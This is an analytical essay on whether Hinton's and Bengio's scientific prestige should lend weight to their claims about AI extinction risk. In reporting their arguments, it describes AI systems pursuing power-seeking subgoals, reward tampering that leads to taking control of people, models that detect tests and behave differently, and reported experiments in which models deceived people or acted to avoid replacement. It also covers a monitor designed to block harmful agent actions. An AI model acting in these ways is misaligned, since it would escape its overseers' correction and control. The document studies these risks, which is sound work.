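# Endorsements of AI risk claims by prominent machine learning scientists: how authority transfers and whether it should

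## Who are these scientists, and what does it mean for authority to transfer?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI systems, including chatbots. In 2023 both warned publicly that the technology might lead to human extinction. Hinton resigned from Google at the start of May and said he now regretted his work (BBC, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, 2023). Bengio had already signed the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked in March for a six-month halt to training the largest models. On 30 May both men signed the extinction statement, a single sentence that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

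The extinction claim holds that advanced AI poses a serious risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control. The claim predates 2023, but it had not previously had backers as prominent as Hinton and Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with fellow deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. LeCun thinks the claim is wrong, and so does Andrew Ng, another famous figure in the field. An outsider who wants to defer to experts therefore has to decide which experts to trust, and on which questions.

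### The scientists and their work

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to calculate the number it passes on. In a network that labels photographs, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores for labels such as "cat". The programmer supplies many labelled photographs and a procedure for adjusting the weights until the scores are right, rather than writing rules for recognising a cat. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.

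Backpropagation is the usual way to work out the adjustments. The program runs a photograph through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and then works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η(∂E/∂w), where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

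Hinton earned a bachelor's degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge and a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh, and spent much of his career at the University of Toronto. He popularised backpropagation but did not invent it alone. The forum post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* calls the method's history murky, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019), which gives the Turing Award, credits LeCun with an early version. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way could form useful internal representations of their data without a programmer's help. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in a contest for recognising objects in photographs. It almost halved the error rate, and the field then took up deep learning in earnest.

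Bengio studied at McGill University and became a professor at the University of Montreal, where he founded the AI institute Mila. His best-known early paper, from 2000, was on language models, which predict the next word in a text. Its model gave each word a list of numbers, and training made the lists for words of similar meaning more alike, so what the network learned about "cat" carried over to "dog". His group later applied a method called attention to machine translation. As the network produces each word of the translation, it calculates which words of the original sentence matter most. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun, 2026) places this work just before the transformer, the network design behind current chatbots.

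LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris, worked under Hinton in Toronto, and then moved to Bell Labs, where Bengio joined him in the early 1990s. He developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small detector at every position in an image, so a network that can spot a pen stroke in one corner can spot it anywhere. These networks read handwritten digits in the late 1980s and later became standard in computer vision. LeCun joined New York University in 2003 and ran AI research from 2013 at Facebook, now Meta, where he still worked during the events of 2023.

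Ng did not share the award. He taught at Stanford and led Google's deep learning team, Google Brain, where Hinton started at Google as an intern. Ng later became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He is probably the field's best-known teacher. His machine learning course went online in 2011, and in 2012 he co-founded Coursera, which sells university-style courses online.

The Turing Award is for contributions "of lasting and major technical importance to the computer field", as VentureBeat reported when the pioneers won it. ACM honoured them for making deep neural networks a critical part of computing. In October 2024, Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics jointly with John Hopfield. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024), Hopfield built a network that stores patterns and can restore a damaged one, and Hinton used it as the basis for the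 Boltzmann machine, which picks out the characteristic features of a kind of data and can generate new examples of it.

Neither prize was for work on the risks of AI. Hinton had been warning about those risks for more than a year when the Academy announced his Nobel. The award added to his prestige but gave his listeners no new information about the danger.

The pioneers have a record of being right when their colleagues were wrong, which is a better credential than an award. When Hinton began his graduate work in 1972, most of the field thought neural networks were nonsense. "People thought I was just completely crazy," he recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* (2019). Bengio and LeCun entered graduate school in the 1980s, when the approach was still out of favour, and stayed with it. This record is a good reason to listen to them on what neural networks could become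 able to do, but it is harder to say how much weight it gives their views on other questions.

### Authority, prestige and transfer

When a heart surgeon says that a valve needs replacing, her patient has good reason to believe her. She has examined many such valves and seen what happens when she leaves them alone, and her hospital tracks how many of her patients die. She has epistemic authority on heart valves, meaning that her word is a reason for others to believe what she says about them. A patient who cannot read the scans and takes her word for it defers to her. Most people get most of their medical beliefs this way, and there is nothing wrong with it.

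Suppose the same surgeon writes to a newspaper that the government should pay hospitals for each operation instead of giving them a fixed yearly budget. Readers who believe this because she is a superb surgeon have transferred her authority from one kind of question to another. They may have some justification, since she knows which operations her own hospital cancelled for lack of beds, and an economist may not. But she has never seen how a payment rule affects hospitals across a whole country, nobody checks whether her opinions on funding turn out to be right, and her department might gain from the change. Her prestige, meaning the esteem in which people hold her, is the same on both subjects, even if she is less reliable on funding.

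So transfer can be reasonable, depending on how much of what made her reliable about valves still applies when she talks about budgets. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "referred expertise" for expertise from one field that someone applies indirectly to another. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement on questions outside their field.

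The pioneers' authority transfers from building neural networks to judging what such systems might do to humanity. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* (2023), an article in a newsletter from Ng's company, lists backpropagation, AlexNet and the Turing Award, and then calls Hinton's thoughts about AI risks "exceptionally well informed". The newsletter gives no other reason for the compliment. Hinton may well deserve it, but a list of his inventions can't show that he does.

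Besides giving people a reason to believe a claim, an endorsement can make the claim respectable, so that a junior researcher or a civil servant can raise it without looking foolish. The organisers of the extinction statement were open about wanting this. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to open up discussion and show how many others are worried. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023) hopes to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can hold in public without embarrassment. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also invites readers to treat the signatures as evidence, since its headline is about top AI scientists giving a warning and it points out that Hinton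 and Bengio are the two most cited computer scientists.

A scientist's prestige is enough to make a claim respectable, but an endorsement is evidence for the claim only if the scientist would have been less likely to give it had the claim been false. If a celebrated physicist began to promote the existence of ghosts, people would find the subject easier to discuss, but ghosts would be no more likely to exist. Listeners easily confuse respectability with evidence, because once they can no longer dismiss a claim as ridiculous, they may feel that they have come to believe it. Respectability can still help people get at the truth more slowly, because more researchers will study a question if they can do so without harming their careers, and they may find better evidence for or against it.

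Whether authority in fact moved from building AI to judging its dangers is a descriptive question, and polls, news archives and government records bear on it. No poll can settle the normative question of whether it *should* have moved, which is about good reasoning. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* describes one person for whom the answers differ. A friend of the author found the arguments about AI risk unconvincing until he heard Hinton in May 2023, and then changed his mind. The author thinks the friend was right to give the pioneers more weight than most other sources but changed his view too much, since nobody can forecast AI with anything like the skill that physicists brought to forecasting the power of an atomic bomb.

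### The extinction claim before 2023

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that machines would eventually take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, made the classic argument in the 1960s, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) retells it. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

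Three people did the most to turn concern about AI into a sustained argument about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked outside the universities, at the Singularity Institute in Silicon Valley. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a very capable system with even a harmless goal, such as winning a game, might gather resources and try to stop anyone from switching it off. It might give people as little thought as people give ants. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, brought the argument into computer science. He sees the danger in releasing a process that pursues objectives better than the humans who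 specified them, when nobody may be able to undo the result.

Most AI researchers avoided the subject of AI risk. Bostrom told The New Yorker that cranks had traditionally occupied the field, and that academics stayed away for fear of being taken for cranks themselves. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main association of AI researchers, gathered colleagues in California to discuss long-term dangers. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the meeting, said the participants generally considered the question interesting but academic.

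In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalled that around 2007 people dismissed AI risk by telling him to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots believed in it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were concerned, the objection became that no real expert was. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* later made the same point, counting most AI experts among the smart people who were not losing sleep.

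Alexander complained that the journalists who made this argument kept quoting the same few experts, including Ng and LeCun. Ng told a San Francisco conference that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Fortune, 2016). LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador attributed such fears to a misunderstanding of AI in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Sceptics thus appealed to the authority of people who build AI well before people worried about AI did. Alexander responded by listing prestigious researchers who did take the danger seriously, including Russell; Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward); and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The list did not include Hinton or Bengio.

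Surveys of AI researchers supported neither side as clearly as its list of names did. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article under the headline that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had asked his respondents only when superintelligence would arrive. He took the 67.5 percent who said it was more than 25 years away to mean that they saw no threat. Russell had given that answer himself, and he was worried. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers directly about harm, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure is weaker support for the extinction claim than it looks, because it includes outcomes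 well short of extinction.

Another survey that year, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, found that the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of being extremely bad on net. A researcher with that view can honestly say he expects AI to go well, even though a campaigner could fairly cite him as seeing a grave danger. This casts doubt on the objection that few experts shared the worry. The objection was stronger if it meant that few eminent deep learning researchers were willing to argue publicly that AI could cause extinction.

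When Hinton, LeCun and Bengio received the Turing Award in 2019, Communications of the ACM reported their concerns about AI, which did not include extinction. Hinton worried about the misuse of autonomous weapons. LeCun mentioned government surveillance and biased algorithms, and thought the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. Bengio had just helped draft a declaration on the responsible development of AI, and said human-level AI might take "a very long time".

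## What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds?

Long before he left Google, Hinton doubted that people could control a superintelligent machine. When The New Yorker asked him about it in 2015, he compared the task to a child controlling his parents. A baby can manage it, he said, because biology has wired the mother to respond, but less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He carried on with his research anyway. He did not expect such a machine before 2070, and he admitted that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

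By 2023 Hinton had abandoned his earlier timeline. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he told The New York Times, as quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*. "Obviously, I no longer think that." He later told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that other people had recognised the danger 20 years earlier and that he had been slow to see it was real and might come soon. According to the transcript at The Singju Post, he said neural networks were then so far behind people at vision and language that it seemed silly to worry about them getting smarter.

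Hinton's view of control changed much less than his view of timing. He revised his timeline because he had changed his mind about how well digital networks learn, a subject on which he is as expert as anyone alive.

### Hinton on digital and biological learning

Suppose a company runs two identical copies of a network and trains one on medical papers and the other on court judgments. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to reduce its own errors. The company averages these changes and applies the result to both copies, so they stay identical and each learns from both sets of documents. With n copies, a weight w becomes w − (η/n)(∂E₁/∂w + … + ∂Eₙ/∂w), where η is the learning rate and Eᵢ is copy i's error on its own data.

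People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the connection strengths in one would be useless in another. A doctor has to put what she knows into sentences to pass it on. Hinton told Bartlett that people exchange perhaps ten bits of information a second, while copies of a network exchange trillions. In 2023 he told the BBC that it is as if there were 10,000 people and whenever one of them learned something, all the others automatically knew it, a comparison repeated in Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*.

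The mechanism is real, but engineers at Google and elsewhere had trained large networks across many machines for years before 2023. Hinton had mainly decided that a familiar fact mattered more than he had thought. His description also fits training better than use. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while customers use it, so one copy doesn't immediately learn from another copy's conversations.

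His other reason came from a project that had not gone as he hoped. There is little evidence that brains send precise error signals backwards, as backpropagation requires, and Hinton spent years looking for a method a brain could plausibly use. In December 2022 he published one, the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network receives a real example, such as a handwritten 7 with the label "7", and then a false one, such as the same image with the label "3". Each layer adds up the squares of its units' outputs, a total Hinton calls its "goodness". It then adjusts its own weights to make the total high for real examples and low for false ones, without needing an error signal from the layers above.

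The brain-like method worked on small problems, but it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well on several of them. This went against Hinton's long-held assumption that making networks more like the brain would make them better. Meanwhile, language models trained by backpropagation were improving faster than he had expected. He told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that it perhaps had a much better learning algorithm than people do. MIT Sloan reported that he was "sounding the alarm" at a conference that week, and listed his change of mind about digital intelligence among his reasons for leaving Google.

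This inference is weaker than the one about sharing weights. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may know more because it has had more to learn from. The brain seems to learn more from each sentence. The weaker performance of one brain-like algorithm also reveals little about the brain, which may use a method nobody has thought of. Hinton may be right that backpropagation packs more knowledge into fewer connections. He is a leading expert judging a question in his own field, but he has not demonstrated the claim.

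### From intelligence to danger

A machine could know more than any person and still do as it was told, so Hinton also has to explain why an intelligent machine would be dangerous. He argues that people will give AI systems goals and let them work out the intermediate steps, because a system that needs instructions for every step isn't much use. He gave MIT Technology Review the example of Vladimir Putin building robots to kill Ukrainians. Putin would not want to micromanage them, so he would let them set their own subgoals. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Putin by neváhal. Nobelista varuje před "docela děsivými" riziky umělé inteligence*, Hinton thought the robots might then find that gaining more power, getting more energy for their chips, or making many copies of themselves would help with the main task.

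This reasoning doesn't depend on how backpropagation works. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set it out in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. Hinton's question about how often a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one doesn't draw on his research either. The examples he has in mind are animals and people, which evolution shaped to compete for food and mates. A machine that people design may not resemble evolved creatures, but that doesn't make it an obedient tool.

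So Hinton's technical knowledge is mainly relevant to whether machines could surpass people, and how soon. When he says such machines might take control, he is endorsing an argument that others had already made, some of them well outside universities. His endorsement is still some evidence for the argument, because he knows how engineers train these systems and finds nothing in the process that would rule it out. But he added little to the argument for listeners who already knew Bostrom's book.

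### Leaving Google

Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI without worrying about how it affected Google's business. He objected at the time to the impression that the company had been silencing him or that he had left in order to attack it. He said Google had acted very responsibly, and he told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about the company, which would be more credible if he did not work there.

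Hinton was also 75 when he resigned. He put more weight on his age in a 2025 interview with the Financial Times, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025) reports that he said he left less from fear of punishment than to retire and speak freely. These accounts don't conflict, because he had several reasons to leave and newspapers emphasized the most dramatic one. His resignation is some evidence that he was sincere, because he gave up a senior post, but it would be stronger evidence if he had not been ready to retire.

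Hinton's remark about praising Google shows that he understood how a speaker's position affects his credibility. Before he collected his Nobel, he said of the prize, "It will make people take me more seriously," in University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*. In January 2025, a radio host in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) proposed discussing his early research before turning to the end of humanity, so that listeners would take his predictions more seriously.

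In November 2026 The Guardian interviewed Hinton before a screening of the documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*. In the film he describes his position as a duty, but translations of the line differ. In the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's version, his reputation makes him a spokesman and he must use all of it for this cause. In the Greek of iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* he risks his whole reputation, and in the Bulgarian of Стандарт's *Баща на изкуствения интелект видя апокалипсис. Нов Чернобил* he stakes it. Using a reputation risks little, whereas a scientist who stakes his reputation expects to lose it if he turns out to be wrong. TheWrap's *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review* quotes him telling the film-makers in English that "my main mission now is to warn people how dangerous" AI could be.

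Hinton isn't being dishonest, since he says his reputation gets him a hearing and doesn't offer it as proof that he is right. But he aims to warn people, and that affects what he chooses to emphasise, so his listeners should keep in mind that he is arguing for a cause as well as reporting what he knows.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio's views changed more than Hinton's. In 2015 he told Popular Science that fear of AI was completely out of proportion with reality, and that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. When he received the Turing Award, he still thought human-level AI might be a very long way off.

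Bengio shortened his timeline for human-level AI after trying ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled realising in the months after the release that he had to revise his estimates radically. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

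Bengio wrote in the essay that for most of his career he had ignored that others could use his research for harm as well as good, because the results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was purely academic. He called this wrong and short-sighted, and he thought he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman systems. He also described how hard it is for a researcher to accept that his life's work might do great damage, which gives everyone in the field a motive to ignore the risk.

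That may well explain why eminent researchers came late to the subject. It also weakens one argument for complacency, that AI's builders would surely have noticed if it were dangerous. But it can't show that the danger is real, because people also have motives for dismissing false alarms.

Bengio set out the argument in his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible, because the brain is a biological machine. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would become more capable than a person, because it can take in more data and exchange information faster. If both are true, somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals. Such a system could be catastrophic unless its goals reliably included human welfare, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

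He then describes how the goals might go wrong. A malicious person could ask a system to cause destruction. A system might also do harm while pursuing an innocent goal, as in Hinton's example of the subgoals. Bengio knows of a third possibility from the technical literature on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its total reward, a number recorded in the computer that programmers intend as a measure of how well it does its job. But a sufficiently capable system could get a higher total by seizing control of the recording than by doing the job. To keep receiving the reward, it would have to stop people from repairing the fault, which would give it a reason to take control of them too.

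This argument is more precise than an analogy with children and parents, because it starts from the quantity that training is supposed to maximise. It still has a gap, because training with rewards doesn't guarantee a system that tries to maximise the recorded number. It may instead produce one with habits that happened to earn rewards in the past, much as people enjoy food without trying to maximise their number of descendants. Other researchers had studied reward tampering for years before Bengio wrote about it, so here too he was endorsing existing work, although he was better placed than most people to check it.

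Bengio answered his critics in July 2024 in *Reasoning Through Arguments Against Taking AI Safety Seriously*. Some critics think human-level AI is decades away. He replies that agreeing on laws and treaties takes years, and that nobody can be sure enough of a late date to justify waiting. Others expect a very intelligent machine to be kind, but he argues that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't determine which goals a system has. Some compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely God's existence may be. Bengio answers that the losses from AI need not be infinite and their probability is not tiny.

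In his replies, Bengio can speak as a scientist about how far current methods might go. But when he argues that commercial competition will lead companies to neglect safety, or that states could verify a treaty, he is reasoning about economics and politics, where an economist or a diplomat might know more.

### The probabilities they have stated

Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe, but he has used that range for different events. When a BBC Radio 4 interviewer asked him in December 2024 whether he had changed an earlier estimate of 10 percent, Hinton said, "Not really," and then, "10 to 20 percent." Another guest, the politician Sajid Javid, pointed out that the number had gone up (Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024) reports the exchange). In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, from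 April 2025, he gave the same range for AI taking over and called it a wild guess.

In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that nobody knew how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The presenter had supplied the 10 percent figure in her question, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). In Vienna the next month, he returned to his earlier estimate of 10 to 20 percent, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. When Kennedy asked him about extermination in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026), he gave no number.

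Bengio has given fewer figures. In July 2023 he told Australia's ABC that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 percent. He has since preferred to argue that the exact number doesn't matter, and told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

| Who | Date | Probability | Event | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
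| Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None fixed | ABC |
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | Okezone |
| Hinton | April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over from humans | None stated | CBS News |
| Hinton | September 2026 | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | A decade | NDTV Profit |
| Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | News.at |
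| Hinton | November 2026 | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates mankind | None stated | Kennedy |

Hinton's numbers don't fit together well. If the risk were 10 percent in every decade, the risk over three decades would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, which is above his range for that period. He could reconcile the two figures by saying that most of the danger falls in the next ten years. He also gives extinction the same odds as a takeover, which is odd because people might survive a takeover. He has said that his figure would be higher if he ignored the colleagues who disagree with him.

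In 2023 Hinton joked to MIT Technology Review that an optimist puts the chance of a family misfortune at 5 percent, a pessimist thinks it certain, and a mildly depressed person says 40 percent and is usually right. He described himself as mildly depressed. In Vienna he divided people into deniers, who put the risk from AI at zero, doomsayers, who put it at 99 percent, and reasonable people like himself, who think it is significant. He also means his own estimate to convey that people will probably be fine if they do the right things.

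Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, objects that a number does not become scientific because a scientist said it. Hinton says that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." The Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika reports both the criticism and Hinton's defence, and Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* gives the defence in English.

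Huang sells the hardware that AI companies depend on, but he is right about this. A passenger would avoid the bus because a mechanic had found something wrong with the brakes, or because one in ten such buses had crashed. Hinton has no comparable record. His 10 percent is best read as an expert's statement that he takes the possibility seriously but does not think it the most likely outcome. The figure isn't reliable enough to use in a calculation, and anyone who quotes it as a measurement claims more for it than Hinton does.

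### What each man proposes

Hinton and Bengio agree that the danger is real, but they favour different kinds of machine. Hinton wants AI systems that care about people. He once used the mother and baby to show how rare it is for the weaker party to be in control, and they have since become his model for survival. In October 2026 he told The Telegraph that "we should make them so they really care about us", and that otherwise humanity would be "toast". He wants this care to last even if the systems become able to rewrite their own programs, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). A mother who could switch off her love for her child would not want to, and he hopes a machine might be similar.

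He has some ideas about how to begin. In Vienna, he said that companies now train a model on nearly everything, so it can imitate a psychopath as readily as anyone else, and then use human feedback to suppress the bad tendencies. He compared this to painting over a rusty car. He would instead choose the training data so that a model learned what good behaviour is before it saw any bad behaviour, and he would spend as much effort on making AI kind as on making it clever. This proposal is close to his own field, and researchers could test parts of it on small models. But nobody has shown that a model trained this way would care about people, or would keep caring once it was more intelligent than they are.

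Hinton also wants companies to prove that a model is safe before they release it. He points to the FDA, the American agency that licenses medicines, and would require companies to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he contrasts this with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects before anyone stopped its sale. He says that suing the maker afterwards was not the right way to deal with it.

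Such a rule could catch many ordinary harms, but it is less suited to human extinction, the harm Hinton fears most. A drug trial gives the drug to some patients and counts what happens to them, and a regulator could not measure the risk of extinction by counting cases. Unlike a drug, an AI system may also recognise that it is being tested. Hinton himself cites research in which AI systems changed their behaviour when they detected a test, so a clean result might mean only that the model had detected one.

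Bengio would rather build systems with no goals of their own. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors, partly in response to experiments in which leading models had deceived people or acted to avoid being replaced. LawZero is working on what he calls Scientist AI, which is meant to explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part of the system proposes explanations for its observations. Another uses them to answer questions and gives a probability with each answer, so that uncertain answers aren't presented as certain.

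The most immediate use of Scientist AI would be to guard other systems. Before an AI agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. Bengio's research is directly relevant to this plan, since much of it concerned how networks represent the world and handle uncertainty. But anyone with an excellent predictor can ask it which action would best achieve some aim, carry out the answer, and ask again, and the combination behaves like the goal-seeking agent that Bengio wants to avoid. Besides making the predictor honest, LawZero would need to keep it out of such a loop, and that depends on the people who have access to it.

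## What did the 2023 extinction statement say, and what does a signature show?

Hinton and Bengio favour different remedies, but on 30 May 2023 they both signed this statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement is a single 22-word sentence, which its organisers deliberately kept short. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted experts to be able to sign it even if they disagreed about the particular dangers or how to prevent them. He thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message.

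### What a signatory agrees to

Anyone who signs agrees that AI could cause human extinction and that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Signers need not think extinction likely, because a very unlikely risk can still deserve priority. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies corresponds to eight million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). A researcher who is 99.9 percent sure that AI will not cause extinction could therefore sign sincerely, as could one who thinks extinction almost inevitable.

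The statement gives no date, so people who fear the next five years can sign it alongside people who fear the next century. It also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. One signatory may be thinking of a system that escapes human control, as Bengio does, and another of a terrorist who uses an obedient system to design a virus. Evidence that engineers can keep AI under control would reassure the first signatory but not the second.

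Signatories also did not have to agree on a policy. Bengio had already asked for a halt to training the largest models. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI was training some of them, supported government licences for their makers and an international safety body like the one that tries to control the use of nuclear weapons.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is vague too. "Alongside" could mean that AI deserves as much money and attention as nuclear weapons, or only that it belongs on the same list. The Center for AI Safety chose the stronger reading in its press release. The headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the text describes the coalition as "establishing" that risk as one of the world's most important problems. The signatories had agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority, which doesn't require it to be as large as the risk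 from nuclear war.

Ranking dangers also takes knowledge that few people have. The professors who signed and who study pandemics or nuclear technology know how bad those threats are but have to rely on others about AI, while Hinton and Bengio know AI and have to rely on others about the rest.

### How a list of names creates common knowledge

The Center for AI Safety wrote in the statement's preamble that one aim was to create "common knowledge" of experts' concern. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

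Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers at a laboratory privately worry about extinction. Each has heard only two or three colleagues mention it, so she assumes that hardly anyone agrees with her and keeps quiet to protect her reputation. Her silence then gives the other 39 the same false impression. An anonymous poll would correct her estimate, but she might still wonder whether her head of department had seen the poll, or would think her a crank anyway. A public list of 40 names helps more because she knows that her head of department can see it too, and she can bring up the subject without first having to prove that sensible people take it seriously.

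Signing first is easiest for someone whose reputation can survive ridicule. Hendrycks's organisation began by showing the statement to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton. The statement then reached several large AI companies, where some employees signed. Hendrycks told Roose that the result was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

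Employees of Google and OpenAI described the same problem in a February 2026 open letter urging limits on military uses of AI. They accused the American government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

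A list like this can show how many people are worried, but their worry may be unfounded. It can also discourage dissent. Once the most honoured scientists in a field have taken one side, a junior researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated may not say so, and her view will go uncounted.

### Who signed, and how the Center presented them

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety released it. The order of the Center's list follows fame more closely than work on the risk. Hinton is first and Bengio second, followed by Demis Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stuart Russell, who had argued publicly for years that AI might escape human control, is twenty-ninth, and Hendrycks is fiftieth.

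The Center labels each signatory either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure". Of the first 50 names, 30 are labeled AI scientists, and 13 of those, including Hassabis and Amodei, are listed with a post at a company that develops AI. Both men are scientists, but readers can't use the Center's count of AI scientists to measure support from people with no stake in the industry.

For journalists, the Center for AI Safety grouped the signatories by achievement: people who wrote standard textbooks, scientists behind famous systems such as AlphaGo, and "three Turing Award winners". The third winner, after Hinton and Bengio, is Martin Hellman, who won for his work on cryptography. The Center's list puts him among the other notable figures. His prize makes the total more impressive, but it isn't evidence that he knows much about AI.

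The press release also gives totals without saying what they are totals of. It names Andrew Barto as an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning but leaves out his co-author, Richard Sutton. The one gap it mentions is that leaders from Meta had not signed. LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, was the most conspicuous absentee, and Ng did not sign either. Readers could notice LeCun's absence because the other two winners of a prize he had shared both signed. They had no such clue about most of the other people who might have signed and didn't.

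### The pause letter and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published two months before the extinction statement, was longer and more specific. It described an "out-of-control race" and called for a six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed at first, but few worked at the leading AI companies. This is unsurprising, because the letter asked those companies to stop what they were doing, while the extinction statement asked nothing definite of them.

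Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wondered whether the signatories believed what they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, some through online forms, and spoke with 21 signatories. The group covered five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

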